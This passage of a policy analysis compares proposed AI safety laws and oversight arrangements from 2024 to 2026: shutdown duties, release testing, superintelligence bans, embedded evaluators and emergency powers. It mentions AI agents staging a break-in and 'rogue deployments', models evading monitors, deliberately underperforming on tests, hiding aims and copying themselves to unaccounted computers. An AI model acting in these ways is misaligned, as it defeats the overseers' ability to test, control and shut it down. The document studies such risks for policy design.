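|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Training, then use or release | A working shutdown; reasonable care against mass harm | Developer | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | State lawsuit and fines |
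| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Release, including open weights | Only that the developer took part in federal tests | Developer, for taking part | Energy Department, which reports but doesn't approve | At least $1 million a day |
| Senate talks (September 2026) | The most capable models | Release | Still under negotiation | Apparently the government | Government, then a federal court | Blocked release |
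| Draft attributed to Anthropic (October 2026) | Frontier developers' models | Release | No risk of harm above a set size | Apparently the government | Registered evaluators and the Commerce Department | Blocked release |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Models from companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal deployment and release | Risk assessments, tests, and safety that keeps up with ability | Mostly the developer | Government or licensed testers | Blocked training or release |
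| California's recommendations (November 2026) | All AI companies, for the basic standards | Training, development and deployment | That the company meets state standards and can shut its models down | Developer | Independent testers and the state | Emergency shutdown |
| California ballot initiative (2025–26) | Models of large frontier companies | Continued operation, and some increases in capability | A plan that matches best practice | Company | A state commission | Lost certification, fines, prison |
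| AI Threat Prevention Act (December 2026) | Systems that could enable attacks or escape control | Use or deployment | Independent safety tests | Developer | Independent testers | Ban on the most dangerous |

### SB 1047 and the shutdown requirement

SB 1047 remains the most important attempt to make control a legal condition. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training and every copy of the model, including modified versions, under its control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, since some systems could become too important to switch off.

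The Hugging Face break-in makes it look sensible to require a stop button before training, since the agents did their damage during a test. In 2024 many people thought this timing odd, because the model couldn't yet do anything.

Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. It couldn't release the model if the risk was unreasonable. No official had to approve the assessment, but the state could sue afterwards if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The first fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing.

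Developers of open-weight models objected strongly. Under early drafts of the bill, a company that published a model might have had to shut down copies on computers it didn't own, which is impossible. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might delete. An amendment then limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

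That amendment answered the objection about shutdown, but it left the duty with almost no effect on open weights. A developer could publish a model and comply by switching off its own servers, while thousands of other copies kept running. Developers had a stronger objection to the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm from modified versions, which would still have applied unless somebody spent at least $10 million on further training. A developer can't stop strangers from training the safeguards out of a published model. But this is also the best reason for the rule, because the harm is no smaller when the developer can no longer prevent it.

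Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He had a point about small models, but this was a reason to add a rule for them rather than leave the largest models without one.

### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a classified testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. Until they complied, they couldn't provide the model to anyone outside the company, whether as a service or a download.

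The bill sets no pass mark, so this does not work like a licence. If the department's red team found that a model evaded its monitors in nine attempts out of ten, the department would have to send the developer a formal report on the risks. The developer could still release the model the next morning, provided it had taken part and supplied everything the department asked for.

The bill's definitions would also need revising before anyone could use them to decide whether a system passes. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. Such a loose definition does little harm in a programme that collects data, but a regulator required to block every model with such an incident would have to block all models.

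Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money and no actual power to regulate developers. The review argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice, and would certainly grow into formal regulation. The sponsors more or less intend this, since the bill would give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

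The minimum fine of $1 million a day is large for a small company but less so for a leading one. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. But the bill sets no maximum.

Congress has done little with the bill. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. In September 2026 the senators pressed for a vote, citing swarms of agents that had hacked public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled no action before a recess that lasted until after the November election, while President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January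 2027. Its testing programme may return in a larger bill, since a long draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has sections with the same headings.

House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have been promoting a bill that would make AI companies build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a House bill from July that would let the government itself shut down or restrict risky models. That authority would help when a company hesitates, but not much when the company hasn't noticed a problem, as happened in several cases that summer.

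### Power to block a release

In September 2026, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators, who included the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

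A power to block the release of an AI system is weaker if the government bears the burden of proof, because an official with only uncertain evidence may lose in court.

The draft bill that Politico attributed to Anthropic in October has a similar structure. Tom's Hardware summarises the report in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under the draft, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models, and the company could pay them as long as this didn't affect their independence. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill reflected proposals the company had openly advocated since June.

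A threshold of this size keeps the government out of disputes about ordinary faults, and it resembles the one in SB 53. But the reported terms specify only how large the harm must be, not how probable. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 50 injuries. An agency or a court would have to set a limit somewhere between a one-in-a-million chance, which probably shouldn't stop a release, and a one-in-ten chance, which clearly should. The threshold could also miss harm that builds up. If it applies to single incidents, as SB 53's does, a model that caused 1,000 break-ins costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without reaching it.

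Anthropic's June framework proposed compulsory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how an agency would use the results to block models or pull them from the market. Testing for loss of control is fairly close to requiring control, but it checks whether a model shows signs of escaping, not whether anyone could stop it.

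### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law that reached further back than release. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and its five principles are:

- a risk assessment every time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- compulsory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block releases and internal training
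- evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match

The waiting period is the best known of these, but it differs from a pre-release requirement because it ends after a fixed time. A company could go ahead after 60 days even if it had learned nothing about the model. The wait does give evaluators time to examine the model before work on its successor begins. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between the recommended 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's own 14 as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic's safety and security staff may still use the model during those 14 days.

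The last principle is the closest to the one-sentence rule, because a company would have to show a matching improvement before it could continue. Its effect depends on what counts as one. The principle would do little about hidden aims if a developer could satisfy it by hiring more security guards, but it would be one of the strictest rules proposed short of a ban if the developer had to show that its audits had become better at finding those aims.

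Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". If so, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's level would still leave the public in danger. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that federal law should generally set minimum requirements that states can add to.

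The bill under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws. When Amodei presented Anthropic's framework in June, the company opposed any such override unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. A federal law that overrides state laws but includes only a narrow power to block releases could leave the public with fewer protections than states might have provided.

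### California tries again

Newsom's government returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, which sets out recommendations that the state and four outside experts prepared. The state would set basic standards for all AI companies, which now write their own frameworks, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human input.

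This revives and extends the central idea of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. The word "verified" is useful because a regulator can time a shutdown drill, whereas SB 1047 relied mostly on the developer's own procedures and a yearly audit. The cap would be harder to enforce. Claude already collaborates on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, so officials would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and companies could simply have a human approve whatever the AI suggests.

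The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what becomes of them.

A group of Californians tried to bypass the legislature with a proposed ballot initiative. It would have created an independent, seven-member AI safety commission, according to *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) from the LAO, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. Large frontier companies would have needed a new certificate every year. To get one, a company would have submitted a plan for dealing with job losses, safety risks and loss of human control, and the commission would have compared it with the best practices it had identified. In limited circumstances, the commission could also have delayed an increase in a system's capability.

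The penalties were much tougher than SB 53's. Fines could have reached 20% of the company's revenue from California, and executives who deliberately broke certain rules could have gone to prison for two to six years. The standard was less strict than the penalties because it compared companies with the best existing practice. That pushes weaker companies to improve, but if nobody can detect hidden aims in AI systems, a company that can't detect them may still meet the standard.

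The LAO expected the scheme to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies, and noted that some companies might change where they invest. Its analysis dates from January 2026, before supporters could collect signatures. The initiative evidently hadn't become law by November, since the state was still recommending compulsory oversight of the kind the commission would have provided.

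### Tests for some systems and a ban on others

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems.

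The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows unlimited internal deployment. Applying the tests before use as well as before deployment would close that gap. The ban also addresses a weakness of testing, because a regulator doesn't have to wait for a model to fail. But somebody must still decide which systems are too dangerous to test and release, and a model that underperforms on purpose could be misclassified.

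### A ban until somebody shows control

Three proposals start from prohibition and then specify what would end it.

| Proposal | Systems | Act | Showing | Burden | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre bill (March 2026) | AI data centres | Building or upgrading | That Congress has passed an AI safety law | Nobody has to prove safety | Congress | No construction |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task | Development | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public support | Whoever wants to build it | Unspecified | Continued ban |
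| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence; separately, advanced AI | Development | Nothing can lift the first ban; rules and a review process end the second | Unspecified for models under review | A new federal agency | Closure of the company; up to 20 years in prison |

Sanders's data centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would halt construction. The post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* explains that building could resume once Congress passed a law to stop AI companies from releasing harmful products. The halt therefore puts more pressure on Congress than on developers. It would not affect models running in existing data centres, and a weak safety law might be enough to end it.

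The Statement on Superintelligence, signed by more than 100,000 people including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is stricter than requiring humans to understand and control AI systems before release, because it would stop development as well. But it is narrower, because it would cover today's models only if they count as superintelligence.

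Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody can prove a technology safe without building it. Nuclear reactors are an exception, but AI researchers have no equivalent of reactor physics for predicting from today's models how a much more capable one would behave, so the objection is serious for now.

### Who could declare a consensus

No scientific body is responsible for declaring that scientists agree. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, comes closest, but it describes the evidence and disagreements without recommending policy. Companies would also have a reason to dispute its verdict, because Bengio signed the statement. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. If consensus required 90% of the panel to agree, any five members could keep the ban in place by dissenting, and governments would fight over appointments.

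In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the long-term effects of advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Opinion may have changed since, but at the time there was no consensus, by any plausible definition, that the technology was safe. It also isn't clear whose opinions should count toward a consensus. The people who know the most capable models best mostly work for the companies that want to sell them, and many hold shares in those companies.

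The more basic difficulty is that experts would have to agree about something nobody has built. Climate scientists reached their consensus by measuring an atmosphere that already existed. AI researchers could at most agree about methods, for example that a certain kind of audit reliably finds hidden aims in weaker models and that there is good reason to expect it to keep working.

In a version that might work, a legislature could name the required results in advance, such as the share of planted aims that an audit must find. An appointed panel would report whether researchers had achieved them, including any dissent, and the legislature would then vote on whether to lift the ban. An elected body's vote is a rough measure of public support, but a better one than a poll whose answer changes with how the question is worded. Other countries would need to reach the same decision, or companies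 would build the system elsewhere.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, propose a permanent ban, which would not depend on consensus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a similar proposal in Britain.

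The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, whether or not developers were ready by then. Those rules, which nobody has written, would determine what developers had to show.

The ban's definition of superintelligence is a serious problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with roughly human abilities. A court could read the bill's definition as covering products already on sale. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that can also work independently for long periods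 and potentially change itself in ways that get around human control.

The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. This may be beyond current science, given Shone and Dunlap's findings on unlearning. The agency could not certify a removal without a way to tell whether the ability was gone or only hidden.

Sanders justifies the bill by pointing out that companies admit they don't fully understand their technology. Yet the ban is permanent, so it would remain even if they came to understand it. A permanent ban makes sense for someone who thinks superintelligence could never be safe enough, or that nobody has the right to build it. But someone who objects because humans don't yet understand or control AI should prefer a ban that can end once they do.

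### Which proposals ask for understanding

SB 1047, the kill-switch bills and California's recommendations call for a way to shut AI systems down. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Senate talks, Anthropic's draft and the Future of Life Institute's proposal rely mainly on testing. The Accord and the Paris Call provide for outside checks but do not make release depend on the results. As their sponsors describe them, none of these clearly requires a developer to explain why its model behaves well. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a consensus that would probably need such an explanation, and Amodei's last principle could require one if lawmakers wrote it that way.

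The bills mostly require things developers can already do or could soon learn. That makes them easier to pass and enforce, but a model with hidden aims could satisfy nearly all of them.

A modest requirement for understanding would add a sentence or two to a bill. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for instance, the Energy Department would have classified tests that the developer had never seen. Before running each test, the department could outline it and ask the developer to predict the result. A developer that predicted badly would have little basis for claiming to understand its model, though one that predicted well could still miss a hidden aim, as Hubinger pointed out.

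## Who would judge, and with what powers

Any release requirement needs someone to judge the evidence and someone with the power to stop a release when the evidence falls short. Most of the people who know enough to judge it work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models, while the officials with legal powers have few specialists.

| Judge | Access | Expertise | Independence | Who pays | Can it stop a release? |
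|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Highest | None | The developer | Yes, if it wants to |
| A hired auditor | What a contract or audit law provides | Better on compliance than on models | Weak, since the developer can hire someone else | The developer | No |
| A licensed verification organisation | Could include unredacted records and staff | A licence can set a minimum | Better, since misconduct can cost it the licence | Usually the developer | No, but it can report to officials |
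| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | High, but there are few of them | Mixed, since the company can end the arrangement | The developer or donors | No |
| A government institute | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | High in a few places | Free of the companies, less so of ministers | Taxpayers | Not by itself |
| A licensing agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on whom it can hire | Free of the companies, less so of ministers | Taxpayers or fees | Yes |

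### Developers, auditors and agencies

A developer that judges itself may rely on weak evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic had to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The staff knew the model well, but they worked for the company that sells it. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

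An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the Illinois legislature asked for the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any serious departures and assess the company's internal controls. State officials can read the whole report, and the public gets a summary.

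The audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. A yearly audit may also come months after a company releases a dangerous model.

A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further. A federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one every six months. The organisation would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. The centre could suspend a licence or refer a case to the Attorney General. But the organisation would review the company on a schedule, and the company could release models without waiting for the result.

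Government institutes can be very good at testing, as Britain's AI Security Institute showed with its quick progress against Fable 5's safeguards. But the institute has no power to stop a release, and it relies largely on companies for access.

Only a licensing agency could refuse permission without asking anyone else. It would also have the most trouble recruiting, since the EU's evaluation unit had just 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. It could delegate some of the work, as the FAA does with Boeing, but it would need enough specialists of its own to notice when a delegate was wrong.

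### How embedded evaluation works

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR this access, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety evidence would help attackers or competitors if published. The arrangement is meant to let evaluators read that evidence and publish their conclusions without publishing all of it. Evaluators can also watch a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it. That would help them understand why training produced this model, which a test of the finished model can't show. An evaluator inside Google, for example, might have noticed that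 a training run was penalising a model's written reasoning.

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can still require redactions. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was difficult because describing some of the redactions would have revealed the redacted information.

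OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in mid-November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delays matter for a release rule because a report that comes out a month after launch can't inform the decision to launch. An assessor whose scope covers a model's internals but not the company's monitoring could find a serious fault and still not know whether anyone would catch it.

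Having four assessors should make it less likely that they all miss the same thing. But METR works inside two of the leading developers, so a mistake in its methods could affect both.

#### Money and independence

Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This arrangement makes METR less dependent on the companies than a fee would, but an evaluator that loses access can't do the work.

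Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting company, to evaluate it. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

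In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to recuse themselves. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

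Gyges is right about authority, and six people can't follow everything that 30,000 agents do. But METR's record doesn't suggest that it hides bad news. Several months before the break-in at Hugging Face, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", though not ones that would be hard to shut down. Embedded evaluators can give a judge good evidence, but they are a poor substitute for one because a company can ignore their warning and release the model anyway.

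### California's verification organisations

Under SB 813, California has until January 2028 to set criteria for voluntary verification organisations. The bill's June 2026 draft, which the legislature later changed, suggests what those criteria might be. It would have required an organisation to be able to assess a system's safety and security, identify foreseeable risks, verify that the risk was acceptable for the system's purpose, and decide whether the system needed further monitoring.

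The same draft listed grounds for suspending an auditor: ignoring the standards, misrepresenting something important in a report, having a conflict of interest, keeping poor records, or behaving in a way that casts doubt on its competence. California Governor Newsom says he has ordered agencies to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, the law that creates the register of auditors.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven-member commission in the draft couldn't know enough to write standards for medicine, finance, power grids and everything else that uses AI. This objection is fair for a commission that covers all AI, but much weaker for a body that covers a handful of frontier developers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that another trade group, the Business Software Alliance, feared a separate Californian regime while national and international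 standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

Even supervised auditors will be tempted to please the developers who pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could shop around for a better rating. AI developers could do the same with verification organisations. A state could prevent this by funding audits through a levy on developers and choosing each developer's auditor.

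*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, recommends building such a system around SB 53. Companies would design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies would check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues ask California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They also warn that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to require, will shape the state's approach for years.

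This would give a future licensing agency much of what it needs, but officials could verify every statement in a company's report and still have no agreed level of risk for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Which models to cover

Legislators usually define frontier models by the computing power used in training, because a developer knows that figure in advance and can't easily dispute it. The figure becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ will not cover it.

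A threshold based on dangerous abilities would track risk more closely than one based on computing or revenue, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule covers it, and it might underperform on purpose. The two kinds of threshold work better together. A developer above a certain level of computing or revenue would have to have its models tested, and the results would determine whether it also needed permission to release them. The agency would need the power to extend the rule to smaller developers, in case one produced a dangerous model by distillation.

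### When to act, and how fast

A check before training can cover security and the ability to stop the run, but it can't test the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. A check before internal deployment addresses harm that AI agents cause on their own, while one before wide release mainly addresses misuse. A sensible law would require all three and make the later ones more demanding, because mistakes become harder to undo with each stage.

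Open-weight models need the strictest check before release because it is the last one they get. The judge should test versions that experts have retrained to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Updates are harder to handle. If a developer releases a model every six weeks and each review takes 90 days, two or three models will always be waiting. An agency could let developers release small updates once they notify it, and repeat a fixed set of tests on each update. It would do a full review if the results changed by more than a set amount or the developer gave the model new tools. The proposed California ballot initiative would have required companies to notify a commission before expanding a system's capabilities, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026).

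Judges also need enough time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and expected that more effort would have brought out higher scores. METR added that testing abilities before deployment wasn't enough by itself to manage risk.

Whether a model is approved automatically when the review period ends may matter more than how long the period is. When Frances Kelsey was reviewing thalidomide, an American drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so she had to keep finding the application incomplete to restart the 60 days. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for approval. Automatic approval in an AI law would put the burden of proof back on the regulator whenever it was short of staff, but without it a slow agency could block a harmless model indefinitely.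 A fair compromise would be a deadline after which the developer could go to court to demand a decision but still could not release the model.

### Emergency shutdowns

A model can also become dangerous after it has passed its review. Several proposals would let officials order a shutdown:

- California's recommendations would give this power to the state.
- The Lieu-Moran bill would give it to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.
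- The outline of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would allow the federal government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The source is the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Under the Lieu-Moran bill, a company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about nine hours, so the fine would hurt but might not make it comply.

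None of these proposals has a clear trigger yet. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act for this. The Lieu-Moran bill leaves the details to the federal cybersecurity agency. The draft attributed to Anthropic would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That wording could exclude a model that was quietly copying itself to other computers but hadn't yet attacked anything.

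The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows what can happen without a proper procedure. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. It used export controls, which Congress had created for a different purpose. The order led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time.

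An emergency law could require stronger evidence the longer an order lasts. An official might be able to stop a model for 72 hours if they reasonably believed it was acting outside its developer's control. To extend the order, the government would have to show its evidence to a court, in secret if necessary, and publish its reasons later. The law could name some triggers in advance, such as a copy of the model running on a computer that the company can't account for, or a failed shutdown drill. Officials should also be able to limit a model instead of stopping it, for example by cutting off its internet access, because hospitals and other customers may depend on it.

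Officials can use these powers only if they hear about the problem. SB 53 shortens its usual reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Agents can do a lot of damage in 24 hours, so the company has to be able to stop them before officials step in.

### Objections to a powerful judge

Large companies might capture the regulator. They can afford to help write the rules, and they employ most of the people who understand them. The field is also small. One author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but agency staff who expect to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to upset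 one. Requiring staff to wait before taking such a job would help, as would publishing the reasons for each decision. Capture is also a risk without an agency, because developers now judge themselves.

Small companies would struggle with the fixed cost of a review. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay $5 million for one, but a start-up with $3 million could not. The best solution is to exempt most start-ups. If a small company makes a dangerous model, the state could pay for the tests, but it shouldn't lower the standard, because the company's size doesn't make the model less dangerous.

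A government with the power to block models could also use it against its critics. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, talked privately about making trouble for the paper over its television licences. People with ties to Nixon later challenged the licences of two of its stations in Florida, though the Post kept them. An AI agency could delay the release of a chatbot that gave unflattering answers about a president. China's regulator already polices political content.

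This is a strong reason to limit what the judge may consider. The law could restrict it to a short list of physical and digital dangers and exclude opinions expressed in a model's output. Commissioners with fixed terms, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would help too. None of these safeguards would stop a determined government, but an undefined emergency power or an export control is easier to abuse than a licence with published criteria.

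The shortage of experts is harder to fix. A law can create an agency in a year, but training people to audit a frontier model for hidden aims takes longer, and those people can earn more working for a developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests would let a small agency check a sample of an evaluator's results instead of repeating every test. For its first few years, an agency would probably have to limit itself to perhaps five companies and a few dangers.

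### Washington and the states

States have passed the main American laws so far, but Congress may override them, as the Senate negotiators' draft would. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed.

A single federal reviewer has advantages over 50 state ones. Developers release the same model across the country, so state reviews would mostly repeat one another, and not every state can hire specialists. The federal government also has classified knowledge about weapons. But the Senate negotiators can't agree on who should run the tests, according to Stan, and Senator Amy Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts. If Congress overrides the states before settling this, it may leave no one with the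 power to test models.

California may act first. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A state order would probably reach well beyond California, since many leading developers are based there. Companies could challenge it in court as an attempt to regulate business in other states. The most sensible division would have the federal government conduct the main review and let states add duties where it does not act.

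### Lawsuits after the harm

Courts can judge a developer even if there is no licensing system. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times covered the case in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

The suit could reveal what OpenAI knew before the test, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. It could also establish what counts as reasonable care, which would give other developers a financial reason to meet that standard. None of this would require a new agency or delay any release.

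Lawsuits deter developers less effectively when the harm is very large. If a model does $1 trillion of damage and its developer has $100 billion, the developer can lose only a tenth of what the public loses, so it has too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap but not close it, because no insurer could cover such a loss. It may also be impossible to prove which model helped an attacker, especially if the attacker ran an open-weight copy at home. Liability is therefore useful alongside a release requirement for ordinary harms, but it is a poor substitute for one when the harm could be catastrophic.

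### International judges

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the speech in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Guterres can't require anyone to take part, and a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

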